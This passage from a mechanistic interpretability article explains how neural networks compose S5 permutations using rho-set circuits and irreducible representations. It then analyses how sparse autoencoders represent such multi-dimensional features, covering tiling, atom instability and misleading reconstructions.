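For the neuron for b₁ and b₅, the left weight is the first entry of ρ(x)a, because the inner product of b₁ with a vector whose entries sum to zero is the vector's first entry. If x moves the contents of place i to place 1, this weight is aᵢ. Similarly, if y moves the contents of place 5 to place j, the right weight is −aⱼ.

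With this a, the two weights equal the numbers in the earlier coset-check example, so a coset neuron is one term of the ρ-set sum. The ρ-set account also determines the output weights, which the coset account did not specify. The weight b₁ᵀρ(z)b₅ is 4/5 if z sends the object in place 5 to place 1 and −1/5 otherwise. After the change of sign, an active neuron lowers the scores of the 24 candidates in the coset by 4/5 of its output and raises the scores of the other 96 by 1/5 of its output.

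### Adding up the 25 neurons

Write z(k) for the place to which z moves the contents of place k.

1. As b runs over the five vectors, the left weight takes each entry of a once, and the right weight does the same with the signs reversed. Whatever x and y are, the neurons' outputs are therefore the same 25 numbers max(0, aₚ − a_q) in some order. These numbers sum to 40.
2. Each output weight is 1/5, minus 1 if z lies in the neuron's coset. The fifths contribute 40/5 = 8 to every candidate's score.
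3. The remaining −1 applies to five neurons, one for each object. For the object in place j, the neuron's output is the positive part of the entry of a at place x⁻¹z(j) minus the entry at place y(j).
4. Set k = y(j) and w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The place x⁻¹z(j) is then w(k), and the score is

$$f(z\mid x,y)=8-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\max\big(0,\;a_{w(k)}-a_k\big).$$

If z is the right answer xy, then w is the identity, every term is zero, and the score is 8. If w swaps two neighbouring places, the only nonzero term is 2 and the score is 6. If w reverses the order of all five places, the terms add up to 12 and the score is −4.

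Because the entries of a are evenly spaced, the sum is the total distance, in places, that w moves the five objects. The scores of the 120 candidates have the following distribution for every x and y.

| Score | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 1 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 35 | 24 | 20 |

Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer gets the highest score for any a. If two entries of a are equal, it ties with a wrong answer, because a w that swaps those two places gets the same score. In general, the margin over the best wrong answer is the smallest gap between two entries of a. For a fixed length of a, that gap is largest when the entries are evenly spaced.

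The proof covers the standard representation and any other irrep whose ρ-set has a permutation representation containing only that irrep and the trivial one. In S5, the only other such irrep is one of the two five-dimensional irreps, which has a ρ-set of six points. For irreps with more complicated ρ-sets, there is only a heuristic argument. When z is the correct answer, the neurons with b = b′, which would count most heavily against it, drop out of the sum.

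### Why every pair of inputs behaves alike

The score depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Wu and colleagues call such a function bi-equivariant. If the network answers one pair of inputs correctly, it therefore answers all 14,400 pairs correctly, with the same margin.

This is because ρ(x) only reorders the ρ-set. Replacing b by ρ(x)b and b′ by ρ(y⁻¹)b′ leaves the sum over all pairs unchanged and removes x and y from inside the ReLU. This step requires every pair to be present and the vector a to be the same in every neuron, since otherwise the terms change value when the pairs are reordered.

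The architecture doesn't force the network to treat all inputs alike. A heuristic explanation is that training tends towards equal margins. Wu and colleagues cite earlier theory that, for squared activations, the weights with the largest possible margin for a given size must have the same margin on every input. A shared *a* is one way to achieve this.

### The sign neurons and the bias

One-dimensional irreps allow a smaller circuit. Let s and t be the signs of x and y, each ±1, so that st = 1 − |s − t|. Two neurons compute ReLU(s − t) and ReLU(t − s), which sum to |s − t|, and the output bias provides the 1, multiplied by the sign of z. This explains why the bias is large in trained networks. The four-neuron circuit that Chughtai and colleagues traced is the special case in which |s − t| and |s + t| have equal strength, so the bias cancels.

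In the worked example, adding the two-neuron sign circuit with a weight of 1 raises the right answer's score from 8 to 9. The four closest wrong answers have the wrong parity, so their scores drop from 6 to 5. The best wrong answers with the correct parity rise from 4 to 5. The margin therefore doubles from 2 to 4, which may be why networks so often learn the sign and standard representations together.

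### Five points or 120?

The orbit the network stores determines whether the four-dimensional subspace counts as one indivisible feature. The ρ-set circuit contains both orbits, one in the individual neurons and the other in the layer as a whole.

The left weight bᵀρ(x)a is the component of ρ(x)a along b. Across the 25 neurons, the left weights for x are the five entries of ρ(x)a, each repeated five times, so the layer as a whole stores ρ(x)a. In the worked example, the vectors ρ(x)a form the 120-point orbit of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), scaled up. This orbit doesn't split into separate one-dimensional properties under the statistical definitions of Engels and colleagues.

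The same number is also the component of ρ(x⁻¹)b along a. A single neuron therefore projects the five-point orbit onto one line, so it takes five values and reveals only which coset x lies in. The layer's joint activity identifies the whole permutation, but a researcher who examined neurons one at a time would find yes-or-no facts about single objects.

### Four dimensions or sixteen?

When all the standard neurons share a single vector a, their left weights are linear combinations of the four coordinates of ρ(x)a. As functions of x, these weights span d = 4 dimensions, and the right weights also span four. The output weights involve every entry of ρ(z), so they span d² = 16 dimensions.

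The ReLU makes it possible to recover the matrix ρ(xy) even though each input supplies only four numbers. In the worked example, averaging a neuron's output over all the inputs with a given product xy gives 0 if the product lies in the neuron's coset and 2 otherwise. The 25 averages therefore carry the same information as the 25 coset checks, which is enough to recover ρ(xy).

The embeddings are harder to reconcile. With a single a, the embeddings in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues should span 4 + 1 = 5 dimensions, but the reported number is 16 + 1 = 17. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy, and later theory doesn't resolve it.

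The standard weights may lie in a 16-dimensional space without filling it. The projections that Chughtai and colleagues used would give the same share of 93 per cent whether the weights filled all 16 dimensions or only four.

The other possibility is that the main network uses several different vectors a, and its scores suggest that it does. In the worked example, the standard character accounts for only 53 per cent of the variance of the circuit's scores. Swapping neighbouring places lowers the score by 2 points and swapping places 1 and 5 lowers it by 8, although the character has the same value for every swap. Choosing the entries of a differently can raise the figure to 57 per cent at most. In the main network, the standard character accounts for 58.8 per cent of the variance of all the scores and the sign character for another 25.9 per cent. Even if the standard neurons produced everything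 outside the sign character's share, the standard character would account for at least 79 per cent of their part, so those neurons can't form a complete five-point circuit with one a. Several vectors a would bring the scores closer to the character, and they would also fill more than four dimensions.

This is an inference from published averages, and measuring the rank of the left weights in the standard neurons would test it directly. In the other S5 runs, characters explained about 62 per cent of the variance on average, which a single vector a and a sign circuit could easily produce together.

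### Why networks prefer the standard representation

The standard representation and its sign-twisted counterpart both have dimension four, but networks learn the standard one more often. Wu and colleagues explain this by the size of the smallest ρ-set. In the sign-twisted version, odd permutations also negate each vector, so the set b₁ to b₅ must include the negatives of its members. This makes ten vectors, and a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

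| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Five-dimensional (b) | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard × sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Five-dimensional (a) | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The table gives 10 as the smallest size for the five-dimensional irrep (a), although Wu and colleagues give 12. The subgroup they name as leaving a vector in place has 12 elements, so it has 120/12 = 10 cosets. Their longer list of permutation representations also gives 10.

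They say that in the 50 runs by Chughtai and colleagues, how often networks learned each irrep follows the size of its smallest ρ-set rather than its dimension. The agreement is clearest at the extremes. Networks often learned the standard representation and never learned the six-dimensional irrep, whose complete circuit would not fit into 128 hidden neurons. The three irreps in between appeared at roughly equal rates, so they provide little evidence about the ordering.

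The irreps of A5 allow another comparison, which Wu and colleagues don't make. The four-dimensional irrep has a ρ-set of five points, and the five-dimensional irrep has one of six. The three-dimensional irreps need at least the twelve corners of the icosahedron, so a complete circuit for one of them takes 144 neurons. The size of the ρ-set can explain why some A5 networks learned a four- or five-dimensional irrep before the three-dimensional ones, which dimension couldn't explain.

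The explanation fits poorly with the earlier finding that hidden-layer width had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. The narrowest networks have 32 neurons, enough to complete only the standard circuit in the table. If small networks learned the other irreps at the usual rates, they must have used incomplete circuits. In that case, the total size of the weights may matter more than the number of neurons, since weight decay penalises the weights directly.

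### Turning the account into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the ρ-set account with the same kind of program that guaranteed only 0 per cent accuracy for the coset account. In this test, the idealised network's weights follow the ρ-set formula exactly. The margin in that network is the same for every pair of inputs, so it can be found from a single pair.

For 100 networks trained on S5, the results were:

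| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | – |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent across the networks, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half of them and 0 per cent for the rest. It reached at least 95 per cent for 45 networks. Another 45 don't fit the account and contribute almost nothing to the average.

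In principle, the running time grows with the square of the group's size instead of its cube, but for S5 the program was only about three times faster. The measured time also excludes the search for the vectors, which happens beforehand. The clustering was the most fragile step, so the researchers ran it several times for each network and kept the result with the best guarantee. They also tried to guarantee low loss, rather than high accuracy, but got no useful bounds.

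The networks that don't fit deviate in one or both of two ways:

- The vector a varies between neurons. These networks have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck in a poor solution. Even here the vectors a all lie in one plane, so the standard part of the left weights would span at most eight dimensions.
- Some pairs (b, b′) have no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that the neurons which are present approximate the full sum, much as one estimates an integral from a limited number of points. Networks trained on modular addition do something similar.

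Deviations also affected 48 per cent of the networks trained on S4 and 78 per cent of those trained on A5, mostly because pairs were missing. Larger ρ-sets seem to make this more likely, and an icosahedron requires 144 pairs.

Both older observations, that neurons use a single irrep and that they concentrate on cosets, hold even in the networks whose overall method remains unknown. In the networks that do fit the explanation, replacing all the trained weights with the idealised ones lowered the loss every time, which supports the explanation beyond what the guarantee shows. This suggests that the remaining differences between the trained and idealised weights are imperfections in what the network learned and not part of its method.

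### Why the matrices have rank one

He and colleagues explain theoretically why each neuron has such a simple form. They prove that a neuron settles on one irrep together with its complex conjugate, that its three matrices end up with rank one, and that each matrix is proportional to a product formed from the other two in the right order. In the notation above, C becomes a positive multiple of BA, and the vector a in A must match the one in B. These are the first properties that Wu and colleagues had found by inspection.

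The proof relies on the simplifications described earlier: squared activations, the complete multiplication table and a loss that is accurate only while the scores are small. It also splits training into a first stage that changes only the directions of the weight vectors and a second that changes only the strength of each neuron.

The theorem describes where the weights end up after unlimited training on the approximate loss. He and colleagues prove that training on the true loss stays close to this path only for a limited time, so the theorem does not establish where the weights end up under the true loss.

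Their experiments used the group of 21 elements, which has three-dimensional complex irreps. They tracked the ratio of each matrix's second-largest singular value to its largest, which is zero for a rank-one matrix. During training, this ratio fell towards zero, the measure of alignment between the matrices rose towards one, and the network reached full accuracy. Wu and colleagues had looked briefly at such groups using real matrices of twice the size and found matrices of rank two, which agrees with this result because one complex dimension counts as two real ones.

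The theorem concerns one neuron at a time. It doesn't say that different neurons share a, or that their vectors b form a ρ-set, and with squared activations there is less reason to expect a ρ-set. If one replaces the ReLU by a square in the S5 circuit above, the score becomes

$$f(z\mid x,y)=2\,a^{\top}\rho(w)\,a,\qquad w=x^{-1}zy^{-1}.$$

This is largest when ρ(w) leaves a in place. But the calculation uses only two facts about the vectors b: they sum to zero, and they spread equally in all directions. Many other sets have both properties, including ones that the group doesn't permute. A network with a squaring activation could therefore solve the task without its vectors forming a tetrahedron or an icosahedron. It would also come closer to multiplying matrices, since expanding the square gives the products of entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y) that the formula needs.

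For abelian groups without real non-trivial irreps, He and colleagues prove that the neurons spread evenly over the irreps and over all angles of the circle, and that such a network gives the right answer the highest score. For non-abelian groups, they confirm the accuracy only by experiment and list the distribution of the neurons as an open problem. That distribution would determine whether ρ-sets form, so the finite shapes in ReLU networks still lack a theoretical explanation.

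### Longer products

The theory of Marchetti and colleagues covers products of k group elements and more general inputs than one-hot lists. Each neuron applies a polynomial of degree k. Each input and the product is encoded by a fixed list of numbers x, one for each group element, which the encoded element rearranges.

Starting from tiny weights, training alternates between two phases. Most neurons are close to zero and barely affect the output, but their directions slowly turn towards whatever would reduce the error most. Then a group of them grows quickly and the loss drops. In theory, each round adds the irrep, or conjugate pair, with the largest value of

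$$\frac{\lVert\hat x[\rho]\rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, d)^{(k-1)/2}}.$$

Here x̂[ρ] is the irrep's part of the encoding, written as a d × d matrix, and its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. C is 1 for real irreps and 2 otherwise. If the encoding gives every irrep the same norm, this reduces to the preference for small irreps described earlier. Other encodings can reverse the order. For products of two elements in S5, a norm 7 per cent larger is enough to put the six-dimensional irrep ahead of a four-dimensional one. The effect of dimension grows with k, so reversing the order in longer products requires a larger difference in norm.

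Marchetti and colleagues' assumptions exclude the standard S5 experiment. They require that the encoding have mean zero and that no two irreps, apart from conjugates, tie for which is learned next. One-hot inputs have a nonzero mean, and they give equal values to S5's two real irreps of dimension four and to its two of dimension five. Marchetti and colleagues also assume, based on their experiments, that neurons stay within their irrep as they grow. In their experiments on products of two elements, in both abelian and non-abelian groups, the irreps appeared one at a time in the predicted order.

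Their network needs many more neurons than a ρ-set circuit. They prove that (k + 1)2ᵏdᵏ⁺¹ neurons are enough for one irrep. For the standard representation and products of two elements, this is 768 neurons, compared with 25 in the worked example. Much of the difference arises because their network must output exact values, not just rank the right answer first. Summed over all the irreps of S5, the formula gives 7,152 neurons for two elements and 97,920 for three.

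These figures are sufficient, but the proofs don't show that smaller networks must fail. In 400 training runs, covering cyclic groups of 20 sizes and networks of 20 widths, the networks learned the task perfectly at about the width the theory gives. Narrower networks often found partial solutions that worked well, though their training was sometimes unstable.

Depth removes the exponential growth in width because group multiplication is associative. A recurrent network processes one element at a time and can reuse a circuit for multiplying two elements at every step, so its width doesn't depend on the sequence length k. A network with several layers can instead combine neighbouring pairs in parallel and finish after about log₂ k layers. Marchetti and colleagues construct the weights for both designs and report that gradient descent reliably finds such solutions, although their theory of training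 doesn't cover these networks. In the recurrent design, the weights that carry the running product from one step to the next connect only neurons of the same irrep. For S5, the neurons of the standard representation would therefore carry a separate record of the product throughout the sequence.

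## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a higher-dimensional irreducible representation?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents features as single directions, so it needs several directions to cover the four-dimensional space of the standard representation. How many it uses and whether they are meaningful depend on the orbit the network stores, the dictionary size and the kind of sparsity constraint.

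No published study seems to have trained an SAE on a network that composes elements of a non-abelian group. The nearest work is *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, which trains autoencoders on synthetic images and finds that a single matrix can explain how their activations change as the images rotate. Rotations of a flat image commute, so circles are enough to represent them. The S5 numbers below are therefore calculated from the SAE objective, while the experiments use synthetic data and language models.

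### What the objective rewards

For an activation vector h, an SAE with atoms dᵢ and coefficients zᵢ minimises

$$\Big\|h-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,\qquad z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h+\beta_i),\qquad |d_i|=1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the coefficients. No coefficient can be negative, so an atom can add its direction but not subtract it. The atoms must have length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. Instead of using a penalty, a top-k SAE keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

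The triangle inequality implies that the coefficients in an exact reconstruction of a vector h sum to at least its length, |h|, and that they sum to exactly |h| only if every active atom points along h. The exact reconstruction with the lowest L1 penalty therefore uses an atom that points along h. Engels and colleagues make a similar argument about the number of active atoms. Two atoms that span an irreducible two-dimensional feature would both have to be active, so a sparsity penalty pushes training towards many atoms that each cover part of the feature.

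Nothing in the loss charges for the number of atoms, but the dictionary has a fixed size, and other features need atoms too.

### Five points need five atoms

The vectors b₁ to b₅ all have length 0.894. If the dictionary contains an atom along each of them, every point needs only one active atom, with a coefficient of 0.894, the minimum possible. The encoder can compute this code easily because atom i has an inner product of 0.894 with bᵢ and −0.224 with the other four vectors, and the ReLU removes the negative values.

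SAEs work best in this case. Without further constants in the model, only a dictionary with these five directions reaches the minimum, so repeated training runs should find the same atoms. Each atom also has a clear meaning, namely that the permutation sends the object in place 5 to place i.

Many SAEs also add a constant vector to every reconstruction, which allows a solution with four atoms instead of five. If the constant is b₅, each atom points from b₅ to one of the other four vectors, and the fifth destination is represented by an empty code. An L1 penalty still favours the five-atom solution, because the coefficients in the four-atom solution average 1.13. A penalty on the number of active atoms favours the four-atom solution, which has 0.8 active atoms on average instead of 1.

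### 120 points allow several dictionaries

In the worked ρ-set circuit, the layer as a whole stores the 120 rearrangements of (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), each of length 6.32.

The five vertex atoms can also describe this orbit, since (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) is 4b₁ + 2b₂ − 2b₄ − 4b₅. The code can't contain negative numbers, but b₁ to b₅ sum to zero, so adding 4 to every coefficient leaves the vector unchanged. The coefficients become (8, 6, 4, 2, 0), with four active atoms. Rescaling the atoms to length 1 multiplies the coefficients by 0.894, so they sum to 17.9.

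At the other extreme, the dictionary could contain one atom for each permutation. Other dictionaries lie between the two:

| Atoms point along | Number of atoms | Active at once | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ to b₅ | 5 | 4 | 17.9 |
| b₁ to b₅ and their negatives | 10 | 4 | 10.7 |
| The differences eᵢ − eⱼ | 20 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Sums of one to four different bᵢ | 30 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Each of the 120 points | 120 | 1 | 6.3 |

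For example, the vector is 4(e₁ − e₅) + 2(e₂ − e₄) in terms of the 20 differences. All five dictionaries can reconstruct the orbit exactly, so the one with 120 atoms has the lowest loss under an L1 penalty.

If the autoencoder instead uses a top-k constraint with k of at least 4, the five vertex atoms reconstruct every point perfectly, so nothing in the objective favours a larger dictionary. With k = 3 they explain at most 95 per cent of the variance, with k = 2 at most 80 per cent, and with k = 1 only 50 per cent. Exact reconstruction with k = 1 requires all 120 atoms.

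### How the dictionary's size decides

An SAE for a small group network could easily have 120 atoms to spare. In a language model, the same atoms could describe other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as an allocation problem. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a continuous shape, such as a circle. Suppose feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and contributes a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ atoms. The best dictionary of N atoms minimises

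$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N.$$

Each time a yes-or-no feature of strength 1 occurs in this model, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no atom and λ if it has one, so the atom reduces the loss by 1 − λ per occurrence.

The table above gives the corresponding savings for S5. With the orbit scaled to length 1, going from five atoms to ten saves about 0.23λ per extra atom, but going from 30 to 120 saves only about 0.003λ. With λ = 0.1, the value that Michaud and colleagues use in their toy experiments, each of those last 90 atoms saves less than an atom for a new yes-or-no feature would, unless the new feature is about 3,000 times rarer than the permutation. So a large SAE could store every permutation separately, while a smaller one would stop at one of the intermediate dictionaries.

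The five vertex atoms are also a worse choice when the permutation feature is rare. The encoder adds 4 to every entry to produce the code (8, 6, 4, 2, 0). When the feature is absent, the entries are all 0 before this addition, so all five atoms have a coefficient of 4. Their contributions cancel in the reconstruction, but the full penalty still applies. The ten atoms in the second row avoid this because their encoder needs no constant.

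### One atom can mix two irreps

A group network breaks another assumption behind SAEs, that each feature occurs on only a few inputs. All the irreps the network has learned are active on every input, and they all depend on the same group element.

If the standard part of an embedding has length r and the sign part has length s, separate atoms for the two parts need coefficients that sum to at least r + s. One atom for the whole vector needs a coefficient of only √(r² + s²), which is always less. If every permutation's squared length is divided as in the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, 93 per cent standard and 7 per cent sign, the coefficients of separate atoms sum to at least 1.23 times the embedding's length, while a joint atom's coefficient equals that length.

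With 120 or more atoms, the lowest L1 penalty therefore comes from one joint atom for each permutation. The SAE would reconstruct the embedding perfectly, but its list of atoms would not show that the network uses two irreps, or which ones.

### A sphere needs exponentially more atoms

The group of all rotations of d-dimensional space is continuous, and the orbit of a vector under it is a whole sphere, so no finite dictionary can have an atom in the direction of every point. If only one atom is active at a time, one can ask how many atoms are needed for every point to lie within an angle θ of one of them.

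Each atom covers a cap of the sphere, so the number of atoms must be at least the area of the sphere divided by the area of a cap:

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^{d-2}t\,dt}{\int_0^{\theta}\sin^{d-2}t\,dt}.$$

For small angles θ, the number of atoms needed grows in proportion to (1/θ)^(d−1), so halving the error in four dimensions takes about eight times as many atoms. When θ is 10 degrees, the squared error is at most 3 per cent of the squared length.

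| Dimension | Atoms for 20° | Atoms for 10° | Axes in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 34 | 132 | 6 |
| 4 | 114 | 892 | 8 |
| 5 | 375 | 5,807 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,205 | 36,904 | 12 |

Above two dimensions, the actual numbers are higher because caps can't cover a sphere without overlapping. The last column shows the alternative, which has two atoms per coordinate axis, one in each direction, with d of them usually active. In four dimensions, its coefficients sum to 1.70 on average for a point at distance 1 from the origin, compared with about 1 for a single nearby atom. Covering the sphere with atoms, called tiling, can therefore cut the penalty by at most 41 per cent, but it requires hundreds of extra atoms.

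Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on such spheres. When every point was at distance 1 from the origin, the loss kept falling as the dictionary grew, and for the higher-dimensional spheres it did not plateau up to at least 10,000 atoms. The gains were small, however. For dimensions 6 to 8, the loss fell roughly as n^(−0.05), where n is the number of atoms, so a hundred times as many atoms lowered it by about 21 per cent.

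When the distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about 2d atoms, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as two atoms for each axis. This is probably because the encoder's fixed threshold prevents an atom from marking out a small patch of directions when the distance varies. For example, an atom that is active within 20 degrees of its direction at distance 1 is active within 62 degrees at distance 2 and is never active below distance 0.94.

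Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so all the vectors in a group network's orbit are equally far from the origin. This is the condition under which tiling continued. Features in language models often vary in strength, which Michaud and colleagues consider the best argument that tiling won't be a serious problem there. They tested SAEs with a ReLU or a JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero, but not top-k SAEs. A top-k SAE compares atoms with one another, so variation in distance from the origin might not stop it from tiling.

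### Does tiling crowd out other features?

In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as the SAE used more atoms on it, and all the others were yes-or-no features. An SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features, because most of its atoms went to the manifold.

In this model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a manifold falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of atoms assigned to it. If β is smaller than α, the share of atoms that lead to new features tends towards zero as the dictionary grows.

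Michaud and colleagues don't know which case applies to real models. For a few SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2, they measured how quickly the atoms' frequencies fall with rank and found slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so the measured slopes would make α negative and don't support that estimate.

The researchers also looked for tiling directly by checking whether atoms have close neighbours. In one set of Gemma SAEs, few atoms had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours never activated. This is evidence against very dense tilings of circles and similar shapes, but weaker evidence against tilings of higher-dimensional features, because atoms can tile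 those without being so close together. In the 120-atom dictionary for S5, for example, neighbouring atoms have a cosine of only 0.9, although the dictionary contains every point.

### The encoder determines which shapes an SAE can isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) analyses the region in which each atom is active. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this region is one side of a hyperplane. An atom can therefore be specific to a concept only if a hyperplane separates that concept from all the others. In a top-k SAE, the regions depend on angle, and every input has the same number of active atoms regardless of how many dimensions its concept occupies.

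They tested the second point with five clusters of points, of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. Top-k SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, k had to exceed 8. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which can activate more atoms for some inputs than for others, reached 80 per cent for nearly all clusters and settings.

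The irreps of S5 also differ in dimension, so a fixed k is awkward for them too. With the vertex atoms, a network that uses the sign and standard representations needs k = 5, one for the sign representation and four for the standard. If it also uses a five-dimensional irrep, it needs a larger k, and an SAE with too small a k would leave part of the activation unexplained.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, SpaDE, whose atoms respond to an input's distance from learned points instead of its component along a direction. It separated clusters that ReLU SAEs did not, but it sometimes split one concept into smaller clusters. If it split the permutation orbit this way, it would again use one atom per permutation.

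### Atoms can change from run to run

For data on a sphere, rotating all the atoms together leaves the loss the same, so the direction they point in depends on the random seed. The data also has equal variance in every direction, so its covariance doesn't single out any axes.

Finite orbits are different if the dictionary is large enough. The lowest L1 penalty for the 120-point orbit requires an atom along every point, so different runs that reach it must learn the same directions. The penalty constrains smaller dictionaries less. For example, eight atoms placed in both directions along four randomly rotated perpendicular axes have coefficients on the orbit that sum to 10.7 on average, the same as for the ten atoms along b₁ to b₅ and their negatives. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the meaningful directions b₁ to b₅ over arbitrary axes.

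Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how much atoms change in practice. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 with 16,384 atoms each, changing only the seed. An atom counted as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They called atoms stable if they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The average atom reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs, and the outcome depended on the type of SAE:

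| SAE | Active atoms | Variance explained | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The unstable atoms spanned nearly the same subspace in each run, so atoms from different runs were often different axes for the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 80 features in general directions and 20 features confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but atoms for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

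One would expect this mechanism for an irrep, but the GPT-2 results don't show that unstable atoms come from irreps or similar features. The unstable atoms' shared subspace had an effective dimension about 60 per cent that of the activation space, far more than four or six dimensions. The atoms also contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and many responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their synthetic model doesn't prove where every unstable atom comes from.

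The test could also miss an arbitrary choice of axes in a small subspace. In four dimensions, 9.4 per cent of all directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 to a given atom. If another run places eight atoms at random in the same subspace, there is about a 55 per cent chance that at least one matches, and with 30 atoms the chance is 95 per cent. So a dense tiling could look stable on this test even if every atom had moved.

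More training data doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same atoms under several conditions. One of these is that all the best solutions have the same atoms, apart from their order, but a sphere violates this condition.

The group network adds a second source of variation, because its own seed influences which irreps it learns. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, lists the probability of learning each irrep as an open problem. A comparison of SAEs would have to keep the network fixed to separate the two effects.

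### Changing one coefficient usually gives an invalid point

Researchers often test what an atom means by changing its coefficient and observing the network's output. For the five-point orbit, setting the active coefficient to zero moves the activation to the centre of the simplex, which doesn't correspond to any permutation. Moving to another valid point requires turning one atom off and another on.

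In the five-atom code for the 120-point orbit, lowering the 8 to 6 gives (6, 6, 4, 2, 0). Every valid code contains five different numbers, so this one has no corresponding permutation. In the worked ρ-set circuit, it would make two answers tie for the highest score. The only change to a single coefficient of the original code that reaches another valid point is raising the 0 to 10. Subtracting 2 from every coefficient then gives the valid code (6, 4, 2, 0, 8). But no input produces a coefficient of 10, so a researcher who stayed within the observed range would never try this change.

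Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that changing a single atom in a language model often has weak or unpredictable effects because it moves activations off the manifold. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This supports treating the values as parts of one feature, but it doesn't by itself show that leaving the manifold is why changing a single atom fails.

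### Accurate reconstruction can still mislead

An SAE can fail by leaving out part of the activation, or by representing all of it in a way that leads researchers to describe it wrongly. A top-k SAE with five atoms and k = 1 misses at least half the variance of the 120-point orbit. With k = 4 it reconstructs the orbit exactly, but researchers can easily misinterpret the atoms.

Researchers commonly label an atom by the inputs that activate it most. The atom along b₁ has its highest coefficient, 8, when the permutation leaves the contents of place 1 where they are, so a researcher might conclude that it detects the 24 permutations that do this. But the atom is also active for 72 other permutations, with a coefficient of 6, 4 or 2 when place 1 receives the contents of place 2, 3 or 4 respectively. Under the researcher's label, these activations would look like noise.

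Bhalla and colleagues found a similar gap between reconstruction and description in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. They trained five types of SAE and analysed only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For concepts such as years, colours and days of the week, they selected atoms one at a time and measured how much of the concept's manifold the selected atoms could reconstruct. Reconstruction levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the manifold's dimension. The SAEs had spread each manifold over many partly redundant atoms, a pattern the paper calls dilution.

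They also prove that an idealised SAE will use a compact set of k atoms for a k-dimensional manifold if it reconstructs the data well enough and its atoms are close enough to perpendicular. The cosine between any two atoms must be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, which is 1/7 for k = 4. The vertex atoms for S5 have cosines of −1/4, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Good reconstruction also doesn't imply that the atoms are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (word pieces). For one type of SAE on Gemma 2, only 2 per cent of the atoms closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million, although the reconstruction was already close to that of the reference. Plausible labels don't imply that atoms are reproducible either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained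 SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any atoms were stable, but automatically generated labels could still score well.

### When discrete atoms are the right description

A network that uses a ρ-set already treats a finite set of directions differently from all others, so a dictionary that contains these directions describes real structure in the network. In the worked S5 circuit, the vertex atoms capture this structure very precisely. Subtracting 4 from each number in (8, 6, 4, 2, 0) gives the five left weights that the neurons read. Describing the layer only as a four-dimensional subspace would leave out these directions.

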